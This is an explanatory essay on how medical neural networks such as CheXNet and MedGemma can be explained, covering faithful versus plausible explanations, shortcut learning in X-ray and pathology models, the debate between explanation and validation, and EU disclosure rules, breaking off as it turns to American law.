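# Explaining Neural Networks in Medicine, and Why Large Models Are Harder to Explain

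## What does it mean to explain a medical neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers supply examples, such as X-rays paired with diagnoses, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the correct answers. Companies already sell medical products that use such networks. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that detects signs of stroke on brain scans and another that marks fractures on X-rays. To explain such a network is to say why a given input led to a given output. People mean several different things by that, and the differences are easier to see with one network described in full.

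### From an X-ray to a probability

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin et al., 2017) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. The network is old by now and simple enough to follow from end to end.

CheXNet's input is a frontal X-ray at 224 by 224 pixels. The network takes three colour channels, so the grey image is entered as three copies, or 150,528 numbers in all. A layer turns one set of numbers into another by taking weighted sums, and the weights are called parameters. CheXNet has 121 layers in a standard arrangement called DenseNet-121, defined in *Source code for torchvision.models.densenet* from PyTorch, a widely used software library. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image. Each filter is a set of 147 weights, one for each pixel of a 7-by-7 patch in each channel, and its weighted sum is high wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The result is 64 maps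 of 112 by 112 numbers. The numbers the network computes between input and output are called activations, and they change with every X-ray even though the parameters stay the same.

Later layers take weighted sums of what earlier layers produced. By the end the image has become 1,024 maps of only 7 by 7 numbers each. The network averages each map, multiplies the 1,024 averages by 1,024 weights and adds up the products plus a constant. Call the total $z$. A last function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

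$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. That figure is the network's probability of pneumonia.

Training decides what the weights are. Rajpurkar and colleagues had 98,637 training images, each with a label that other researchers had extracted automatically from a radiology report. For each image they computed a penalty,

$$L = -w_+\,y\log p - w_-\,(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

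where $y$ is 1 if the label is pneumonia and 0 if not. The penalty is large when the network puts a low probability on a true label. An algorithm works out, for every parameter, which small change would lower the penalty, applies all the changes at once and moves on to the next 16 images. The factors $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the shares of negative and positive images in the training set, so that the pneumonia cases carry as much weight in total as all the others together.

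Because of this weighting, an ideally trained network would output 0.5 for an X-ray whose real chance of carrying the label equals the training-set average, even if that average is one in a hundred. The "probability" on the screen therefore also needs to be explained.

On 420 test images, the network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Four radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best of them scored 0.442. Rajpurkar and colleagues then replaced the network's single output with 14, one per disease, and many later classifiers have the same form. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), which describes a library of chest X-ray models, gives a sample result: 0.36 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), 0.72 for consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), and 0.90 for infiltration.

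Anyone with the file can inspect every number in this procedure, but nothing in the file explains what the numbers mean. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A printout of the 1,024 averages would be a complete record of the network's last step, but a radiologist couldn't use it because nobody assigned a meaning to any of the averages.

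### What a language model does differently

Most models that answer clinical questions in words are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. MedGemma, a family of open-weight medical models from Google (their parameters are public), has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). A separate image encoder also turns images into tokens. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025), which compares the two models on disease classification, reports that an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 256 tokens, which enter the same sequence as the words.

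In the smaller MedGemma each token is a list of 2,560 numbers, and the lists pass through 34 layers. Most of the exchange between tokens happens in attention heads. A head computes two short lists for each token, a query $q$ and a key $k$, and uses them to decide how much token $i$ should draw from token $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over all the tokens that token $i$ can access. In the phrase "no sign of pneumothorax", a head might carry information from "no" to "pneumothorax". Unlike the X-ray classifier's filter weights, which are the same for every patient, attention weights change with each input, so information takes different routes for different questions.

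After the last layer the model has a score for every token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and every round depends on the tokens already chosen. The pick may also involve chance, which is one reason why, as Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, point out, the same question can get a different answer on a second run. (Google's developers turned the randomness off for MedGemma's medical tests.)

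What there is to explain depends on what the model outputs. CheXNet gives one number for pneumonia, and one can ask what raised or lowered it. In *MedGemma vs GPT-4*, the language model received a multiple-choice prompt and wrote the name of a disease, which software then converted back into a label. When a model writes a free-text report, it is less obvious which of its many token choices count as the diagnosis.

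### Documents, reasons and computations

A hospital that asks for a "transparent" X-ray classifier could receive documents about its data and testing. For CheXNet, these would include the number of patients the data came from (30,805) and the fact that software extracted the labels. They would also show that the test used only frontal views, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. A buyer can learn from these documents where the tool is likely to fail, but not why Mrs Smith's X-ray got 0.72.

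A patient's doctor needs to know why the network made its prediction for that patient. CheXNet produces a heat map, or saliency map, which marks the regions of the chest X-ray that contributed most to that prediction.

A heat map shows where in the image the evidence lay, but not how the network interpreted it. An investigator who wants to know how the network would behave on patients unlike any in the test set also needs an account of its internal computation that explains what each of the 1,024 maps responds to and how earlier layers build them.

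A model can have a lot of one of these and none of the others. Google's report on MedGemma lists the training data by source, including 231,483 chest X-rays from one American collection, and anybody can download the parameters. But readers can't work out from the list why the model gave a particular answer. In *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing*, Soin, Bhatu and colleagues (2021) used cryptography to let a hospital test a vendor's X-ray model without seeing any of its parameters. The accuracy scores matched those of an ordinary test. The hospital gets solid evidence that the model works on its patients, but doesn't learn how it works.

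Inconsistent definitions make this question harder to answer than it should be. Mesinovic and colleagues count documentation as transparency, and they define interpretability by how well the inputs account for a prediction. Fourteen months later, Barbosa and colleagues, writing about the same field, define interpretability as the clarity of the model's inner functioning. Two people can therefore agree that a clinical model must be "interpretable" and want different things. Transparency is the broader term, most useful for openness about a system in general, including its documentation and any insight into how it computes.

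### Plausible and faithful

An explanation that makes medical sense to a doctor may still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties, either of which an explanation can have without the other: plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

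An explanation can seem right to doctors and still misdescribe how the network reached its answer. One image in the CheXNet paper shows a patient with a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and a chest tube, the drain that doctors insert to treat it. The network labeled the image correctly. In the caption, a radiologist credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung, and most doctors would accept that. But chest tubes appear mainly in patients whose pneumothorax doctors have already found, so a network could score well by detecting tubes. The tube would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the disease. A network that relied on tubes would fail the patients who need it, because they haven't been treated yet and have no tube.

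The heat map cannot decide between the lung and the tube. It comes from the 7-by-7 maps at the end of the network, so each cell stands for a block of about 32 by 32 pixels, and a tube that lies over the collapsed lung would light up the same cells. Rajpurkar and colleagues did not test one reading against the other, and the caption may well be true. A test is not hard to describe: edit the tube out of the image and run the network again, then put the tube back and make the lung look normal. If the output drops only when the tube goes, the caption is plausible and false. (Edited images can carry traces of the editing, so in practice a careful experimenter would need controls.)

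An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed, whether or not that is good medicine. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning by Camburu against confusing a faithful explanation with the correct argument for the task. "There is a tube, therefore the lung has collapsed" is poor radiology, but if that is what the network computed, the explanation is faithful and the developer would want to know about it.

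This confusion appears in serious medical writing. Mesinovic and colleagues propose that a faithfulness metric might check whether a language model's explanation for choosing a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. Agreement would show that the explanation is medically sound, but the model could still have picked the drug because its name was common in the training text, and produced the guideline's reasons afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a clearer case, in which developers train a separate component on explanations written by humans and attach it to a model. The component's output will sound right because it was trained to imitate people's explanations, but it may have no connection with the model's decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and it is hard to disagree when a doctor might act on it.

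Researchers have three families of method for producing explanations, and the question of faithfulness arises differently in each:

- Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to a model after training, as a heat map does, and so it may misdescribe the model.
- A model that is interpretable by design has a structure that lets people follow its computation directly, so that much of the explanation is the model itself.
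- Mechanistic interpretability studies the representations and computations inside a network, for instance by extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders or tracing circuits, and tests its claims by changing internal components and measuring what happens to the output.

Barez and colleagues distinguish methods by whether they use such interventions, because finding information in the activations does not show that the model uses it. They also acknowledge that mechanistic work takes substantial resources and often gives incomplete explanations.

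### How large is a large model?

Medical models differ in size by a factor of billions, so whether these methods work mainly on smaller models, as people often say, depends on what counts as small.

| Model | Parameters | Relative to the X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score that weighs 30 measurements | 31 | about 1/220,000 |
| Chest X-ray classifier (DenseNet-121, one output) | 6.95 million | 1 |
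| MedSigLIP, general image encoder tuned on medical images | 400 million | 58 |
| MedGemma 4B | 4 billion | 575 |
| MedGemma 27B | 27 billion | 3,900 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 25,000 |
| A language model with a trillion parameters | 1,000 billion | 144,000 |

The risk score is a weighted sum with one coefficient for each measurement, plus a constant, so a nurse could recompute it on paper. PyTorch lists 7,978,856 parameters for the version of the X-ray classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Replacing the last layer with a single output leaves 6,954,881. Reading those aloud at one per second would take eighty days, and reading the parameters of the larger MedGemma model would take more than 850 years.

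MedSigLIP is the image encoder inside MedGemma, which Google also released on its own. Google started with a general image encoder and trained it further on a mixture of the original general images and medical ones, with the medical images weighted at only 2%. Of the roughly 33 million medical image-text pairs, 32.6 million were patches of pathology slides, so MedSigLIP is the closest model in the table to the foundation models (large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) that pathologists use. The first MedGemma is available with 4 or 27 billion parameters, and the later version 1.5 with 4 billion only. The number of layers is a poor guide to a model's size. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers and MedGemma 4B has 34, while the smaller X-ray classifier has 121.

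"Small" and "large" have no fixed meaning for these models. Soin and colleagues complained that earlier encryption systems could not handle the "large models" that medical imaging needs, and the model they had in mind has seven million parameters. It was large for their purpose, because encryption raised the time per image from 0.3 seconds to 15 minutes and required the two computers to exchange 60 gigabytes. Google Research's *MedGemma* announces a 27-billion-parameter version for images and text, almost 4,000 times the size of Soin's model, and describes the collection it belongs to as "lightweight".

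Whether a network counts as too large to explain depends on the year as much as on the method. In 2017, Rajpurkar and colleagues described DenseNet as a way to make "very deep networks" trainable, but nobody would now call a model with seven million parameters big. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers examined individual neurons by hand in the mid-2010s, and that by mid-2024 sparse autoencoders were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. In 2016, it was probably true that researchers could look for concepts only inside small networks. Anyone making that claim today would need to specify a parameter count and a method so that others could check it.

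## Why is transparency treated as a basic requirement in healthcare?

Doctors use many things they can't explain. Some drugs act on the body in ways nobody fully understands, and few clinicians could describe how a CT scanner produces an image. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) asks why an opaque neural network should trouble anyone more than these do. Grote argues that opacity matters when it stops people from doing something they need to do. Anyone calling for transparency therefore needs to say what it is for, and different purposes in medicine require different kinds of transparency.

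### What people need it for

The most urgent purpose of transparency is to find errors before they harm patients. A network can score well for a bad reason, as when a pneumonia risk model rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. To catch such problems before using a network, a hospital needs an account of how the network behaves across all patients. An explanation of one prediction covers only one instance of that behavior. Grote, following Kathleen Creel, calls the lack of an overall account "functional opacity" and the lack of an account of one particular output "run opacity". Documentation can also help inspectors find errors. For example, an inspector who reads in the data sheet that all the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital knows to check whether the network has learned to recognize the hospital instead of the disease.

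Assigning responsibility for an error depends largely on documents. Suppose a network misses a tumour and the doctor accepts its result. The fault could lie with the developer who chose the data, the hospital that bought the tool for patients it didn't suit, or the doctor. To determine who was at fault, an investigator needs the test results, the version of the model and a record of what the screen showed. But Grote adds that a doctor can fail in due diligence by treating a patient on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it. To avoid this, the doctor needs a faithful explanation of the prediction for that patient.

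For informed consent, Grote would have a consent form or the doctor tell patients in general terms how the tool works. He doesn't think they need an explanation of their own result in simple language, because interpreting charts and statistics burdens them too much. I would also tell them what the tool is designed to achieve.

A program that ranks treatments by expected survival is a poor guide for a patient who would give up some months of life to stay mobile. The patient can only raise this if someone tells them what the ranking is based on.

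A patient who wants to contest a decision needs a more specific explanation. Mesinovic and colleagues want patients to be able to check how a system uses their data and whether the outcome is correct. If a triage program places a woman low on a waiting list, for example, she needs to know which entries in her record lowered her score and whether a different entry would have moved her up. An explanation that identifies a change to the input that would change the output is called a counterfactual explanation. If it sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the program produced her score, she would spend her appeal correcting the wrong entry.

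Some researchers also hope to learn medicine from the models. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, mentions networks that can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find hard. A later team designed visual measurements by hand and found a few that differ between the sexes. These accounted for only part of the networks' accuracy, and it remains unclear whether the networks use the same ones. Learning from a model requires the most demanding kind of explanation, one that describes the internal computation in terms a doctor could apply. A heat map isn't enough because, as Grote points out, a doctor who sees an unexpected region highlighted can't tell whether it is a discovery or an artefact.

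### The pneumonia classifier that recognised the hospital

Experiments support the argument from safety. In the best known, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt CheXNet and tested whether it would work at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

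The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia at the two original sites and 77% in Indiana.

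Zech and colleagues then tried a model that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. It scored 0.861. Most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the patients without pneumonia came from the NIH, so knowing the hospital was nearly enough to tell the two groups apart. A network trained to identify the hospital from the image was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

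None of this proves that the pneumonia classifier used the hospital. For that, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split. With equal rates at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled patients and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it was 0.899 on pooled patients and 0.641 in Indiana. The more the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network looked at home. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough. The 95% interval for the 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.)

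The same problem can arise within a single hospital. Another network perfectly distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% among the inpatient X-rays and 32.8% among the emergency ones. The emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners, and the archive stored those images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

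### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

During the pandemic, several teams built COVID-19 detectors by combining positive X-rays from one source with negative ones from another, so any feature that differed between the sources could be used to tell positive images from negative ones. DeGrave describes a study, published in its final form in 2021, in which he, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such detectors. One of their datasets combined 408 positive images from a public collection, many of them cropped from journal figures, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The other combined 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from hospitals in a single region.

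A network trained on the NIH combination had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on the regional dataset, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the regional dataset had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from that dataset and 0.70 on the NIH combination.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the lettering that marks left and right, the edges of the image and the shoulders. The researchers edited images to test whether these features affected the network's output, which nobody did for CheXNet and the chest tube. When they moved the left/right marker from a positive X-ray to a negative one, the output rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had as large an effect only a few times in a thousand. Putting the negative X-ray's marker on the positive one lowered the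 output, as expected, but it remained at nearly 99%. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the test on a random sample of X-rays.

Cropping every image to its central 75%, which removes the lettering, did not improve accuracy on outside data. DeGrave attributes this to the many redundant shortcuts in the images, which let a network use others when one is removed. Training on positive and negative images from the same hospitals and the same period did help, raising the AUC on outside data from 0.70 to 0.80 with about a twentieth of the images.

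The size of the network made little difference. Nine other architectures had the same problem, and simpler models, including a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs), did not eliminate the gap. Small models may be easier to explain, but they can still learn shortcuts.

### Networks that detect recorded race

Researchers in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies could name some of the cues the networks used, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) could not in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible from an X-ray. Networks trained on one of three large chest X-ray collections and tested on the others reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

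The team tested the likely explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. They usually did about as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. Heat maps highlighted no consistent region, and when the researchers covered the highlighted areas, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

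These networks learned to predict race because the researchers trained them to, and a network trained to find pneumonia may not use the same information. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the same warning about networks that can predict a patient's hospital. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish any new disparity in performance, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability", which their experiments did not test. Their concern does have a basis, since earlier work had found that chest X-ray models wrongly cleared more Black and female patients than White and male ones.

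Results also differ between kinds of data. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound and remained accurate at other institutions. Race prediction was less accurate, generalized poorly, and seemed to depend on known confounders. By contrast, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

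### Do foundation models have the same problem?

The networks described so far are all small by current standards. Pathology offers a good test of whether training on far more data would fix their problems, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten public models that turn images of tissue into lists of numbers for other software to classify. Its robustness index compares how strongly biology and hospital affect those lists. Roughly, biology dominates if the images a model places nearest to a given image share its cancer type, and the laboratory dominates if they share its hospital.

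All ten models strongly encoded the hospital, which was easier to predict than the cancer type. The study also traced errors in cancer classification to images of other classes from the same hospital, so the hospital signal was contributing to wrong answers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93 to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models, and that only Virchow2 had an index above 1, where biology just outweighs the confounders. It also cites an analysis of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692), but none was fully robust.

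Scale seems to help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, and the foundation models beat older networks on slides from the institution that supplied the training data and on slides from elsewhere. The best still lost 6 to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss. Researchers are also trying to make the foundation models themselves more robust. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) retrains ten of them and tests the results on tissue from 34 medical centres.

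The evidence for X-ray models is closer to Gichoya's because it mostly shows what information is present. *SHORTKIT-ML* applied 13 detection methods to the representations of medical images and still found demographic information when it compared only patients with the same diagnosis. But three of the methods raised a flag every time, and on average only three or four of the other ten agreed, so the choice of detector strongly affects whether an auditor reports a shortcut.

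### The case for testing instead

Several philosophers and medical researchers accept that neural networks take shortcuts but think explanation is the wrong remedy. Alex John London set out this position in 2019. In Grote's summary, the argument starts from a similarity between medicine and deep learning, which both produce tools that work before anyone knows why. Medical researchers have learned to be wary of mechanistic explanations, because a treatment that should work in theory often rests on an incomplete understanding of the body. Evidence-based medicine therefore puts expert opinion at the bottom of its hierarchy of evidence and randomised trials near the top, and treats laboratory work on mechanisms as indirect evidence.

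A randomised trial can show that a treatment works without explaining how, because chance decides who gets it. On average, the two groups then have the same mix of ages, severity and unmeasured factors, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment. London would judge neural networks in the same way. He thinks explanations are even less trustworthy for networks than for drugs, because networks learn associations and a causal explanation of their output is likely to mislead. On this view, it is a double standard to require an explanation for a network but not for a drug.

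London's standard is demanding because it requires evidence that patients do better, which an accurate diagnosis doesn't guarantee. DeGrave reports that there is evidence of meaningful clinical benefit for only a few of the AI devices approved in the United States, so most of them would fail London's standard.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in healthcare. They argue for thorough validation over explanations of single predictions. One reason to agree is that a convincing heat map for one patient doesn't show how often the network is wrong. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also worked on the study of recorded race, in which heat maps did not help explain the network's predictions. Even Mesinovic and colleagues, who want to require explainability in medical language models, cite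 the 2021 paper in support of rigorous validation.

Also in 2021, Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that a doctor can be justified in trusting an opaque model if it comes from a reliable process. This view, called computational reliabilism, comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. They name four grounds for judging the process reliable: verification and validation, analysis of the model's robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. Transparency can serve as a further safeguard, but they don't think it can justify trust by itself.

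### Grote's reply

Grote accepts much of this. He agrees that patient outcomes are what count, and that a model's transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to generalise well. But he thinks reliability leaves problems unsolved.

One argument for transparency is that trial results generalize less reliably for networks than for drugs. If a drug trial included the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect a similar effect in ordinary practice. A network may fail at another hospital in the same city. Grote's example is a model for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development. In a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs ungradable. This is a good reason not to rely on a single trial, but a weaker reason to require transparency. People discovered the problem by using the tool on site, and an explanation of the network's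 internals would not have revealed it.

Grote also argues that a model's good overall performance may not show that it is right about a particular patient. He acknowledges that the same is true of drugs. But a doctor can often see that a drug isn't working and stop it, whereas a patient whom a network wrongly clears may go home without anyone noticing the mistake.

His objection about the doctor's role is harder to answer. If a track record is the only reason to believe an output, the doctor has no basis for overriding it in a particular case and can only defer. That matters most in rare diseases, where the track record is thin and where a disagreement between doctor and model is hard to settle. It also leaves the doctor with little to discuss with the patient. (Whether explanations actually make doctors better at overriding wrong outputs is an empirical question, and Grote knew of no realistic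 clinical study that had settled it.)

Grote criticizes Durán and Jongsma as vague because they do not specify how robust or accurate a model must be. They define a model as reliable if it is more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad predecessor could qualify. Grote prefers models with an interpretable structure, an approach that Cynthia Rudin made popular.

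Reliabilism addresses the safety argument for transparency but hardly addresses some of the others. Knowing that the program is right 95% of the time doesn't help the woman on the waiting list if her own record contains an error. A researcher looking for a new sign of disease can't find it in a trial result.

### Which shortcuts would testing have caught?

The studies can settle part of the dispute over safety. For each shortcut, we can ask what an ordinary accuracy test at an outside hospital would have revealed, and what else would have exposed the shortcut.

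| Possible shortcut | Accuracy at an outside hospital | Another way to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, in the pooled pneumonia model | Falls from 0.931 to 0.815 | Score each training hospital separately |
| Lettering, in the COVID-19 models | Likely contributes to the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 | Swap the letters between images |
| Patient's sex, in the COVID-19 models | May not fall | Compare patients of the same sex |
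| Chest tube, for a collapsed lung | May not fall | Test on patients without a tube |
| Recorded race | May not fall | Compare error rates between groups |

The pneumonia model's AUC fell even without a test at an outside hospital. It was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, both below the 0.815 from Indiana. The model reached 0.931 only in the pooled test, where telling the two hospitals apart raised its score, so doctors at either hospital would not have seen that accuracy.

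An outside test can also miss a problem because it is too small or because the hospital was chosen for convenience. Zech and colleagues tested a network trained only on NIH images. Its AUC was 0.750 on NIH images and 0.725 on images from Indiana, a difference well within chance, but it dropped to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A buyer who had tested the network only in Indiana would have concluded that it performed about as well at other hospitals.

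Some shortcuts still work when a model is used at a new hospital. In both COVID-19 datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive cases, and DeGrave found that the same kind of network could learn to recognise sex from an X-ray and still do so at outside hospitals. A detector that used sex as a cue would therefore keep that part of its accuracy there. He infers that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of the disease, but nobody measured the share directly.

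Outside testing is even less likely to reveal that a network relies on chest tubes, since doctors everywhere use them. Tests on subgroups of patients did eventually reveal this reliance in some networks. London could reply that a randomised trial in an emergency department would have revealed it too, since most patients arrive there without a tube. That is right, but the trial would have exposed patients to the network's mistakes.

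For race, testing works better than explanation. Heat maps and image filters did not reveal what the networks were using, but error rates can be compared between groups without knowing this. Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing performance by race, sex and age. Removing the information would be difficult, and for hospitals and scanners it might also be unwise. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* points out that the hospital and scanner can also track how ill patients are, so a model forced to ignore them may lose medically useful information along with the shortcut. A cleaner check is to scan the same piece of tissue on several machines, because any change in the output must then come from the scanner.

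Most of the checks in the table's last column require somebody to suspect the cue first. Explanations can suggest which cues to check. Heat maps drew attention to the lettering on the COVID-19 images, and the swapping experiment then confirmed that it mattered. But a few heat maps are not enough. Other teams working with similarly confounded data had each published between one and three and noted no shortcuts. DeGrave recommends examining explanations across a whole population of images, and he found that doing this rigorously takes a lot of labour and may require medical expertise.

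## What must developers of medical AI disclose by law?

Developers mostly have to disclose documents. In the European Union and the United States, a developer of medical AI may have to describe what the product is for, how well it did in tests and where it is likely to fail. A few rules entitle someone to a reason for a particular decision. None of the rules covered here requires a developer to explain what a trained network computes between its input and output, although European inspectors will be able to demand access to the network itself.

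### What Article 13 asks for

The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The main disclosure duty is in Article 13, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page gives its text as of July 2026. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy found in testing and foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also cover, "when appropriate", performance on particular groups of people and information about the training data.

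If these rules applied to CheXNet, the pneumonia classifier, its developer would presumably have to warn doctors that an output of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance of pneumonia. Once the developer knew that a rebuilt version had lost accuracy at an outside hospital, the instructions would have to include that too.

The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". This most naturally means that a developer must describe an explanation feature, such as a heat map, only if the product has one. A regulator could still argue that nobody can interpret an output of 0.72 without an explanation, and Article 13 doesn't specify how much help with interpretation a developer must provide.

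All of this information goes to the hospital. Article 13 gives patients nothing.

### When the European duties reach medical devices

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act must comply from 2 December 2027, and products covered by the safety laws in Annex I must comply from 2 August 2028. The later date applies to medical devices because the Omnibus names the regulations on medical devices and on laboratory diagnostics among the laws in Annex I.

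A device is high-risk by this route only if an outside body must assess it, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. The device regulation usually requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) are meant to help developers classify their products, but the Commission published them only as a draft for comment.

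Annex III of the AI Act classifies some medical software as high-risk because of its use, including programs that sort emergency patients by urgency and programs that set prices for health insurance. A triage program may also be a medical device, in which case the Omnibus requires its developer to follow the assessment procedure for devices. But Annex III alone is enough to make the program high-risk, so a cautious developer would plan to comply by the 2027 date.

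Many products will escape for longer. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. An X-ray classifier launched in 2027 and left alone could stay outside Article 13 for years. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

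The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of them can be limited because product law already gives equal protection, and Article 13 is among the articles it may limit. A reform of the device regulations could go further. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the Commission's proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. The Omnibus made a similar change for machinery by moving it to another part of Annex I, where Article 13 doesn't apply directly. It didn't move medical devices, so the change for them is still only a proposal.

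Until August 2028, most disclosure duties for medical AI come from the device regulations. These require instructions for use and a technical file, as they do for an infusion pump.

### What a patient can demand in Europe

The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out a right to an explanation. A person has this right if they believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the decision was based on a high-risk system's output and had legal or similarly significant effects. The hospital or other user of the system, not its developer, must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

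This right covers only the uses in Annex III. The woman whom a triage program placed low on a waiting list might have it if the program handled emergency patients, but a patient whose cancer an X-ray classifier missed would not, however serious the result. Even for the woman, a hospital could meet the requirement to explain "the main elements of the decision" with a sentence about her blood pressure and age, without knowing how the network combined them.

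Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to refer to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In a 2025 case about a credit score, involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula would not meet this duty. It suggested that telling the person how different data would have changed the result might be enough. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, requires no account of the internal computation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when software effectively makes the decision by itself, so they rarely help a patient whose doctor looked at a score and then decided.

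### The American test of independent review

Under American law, a developer can keep its software from being regulated as a medical device if doctors can check the software's advice for themselves.

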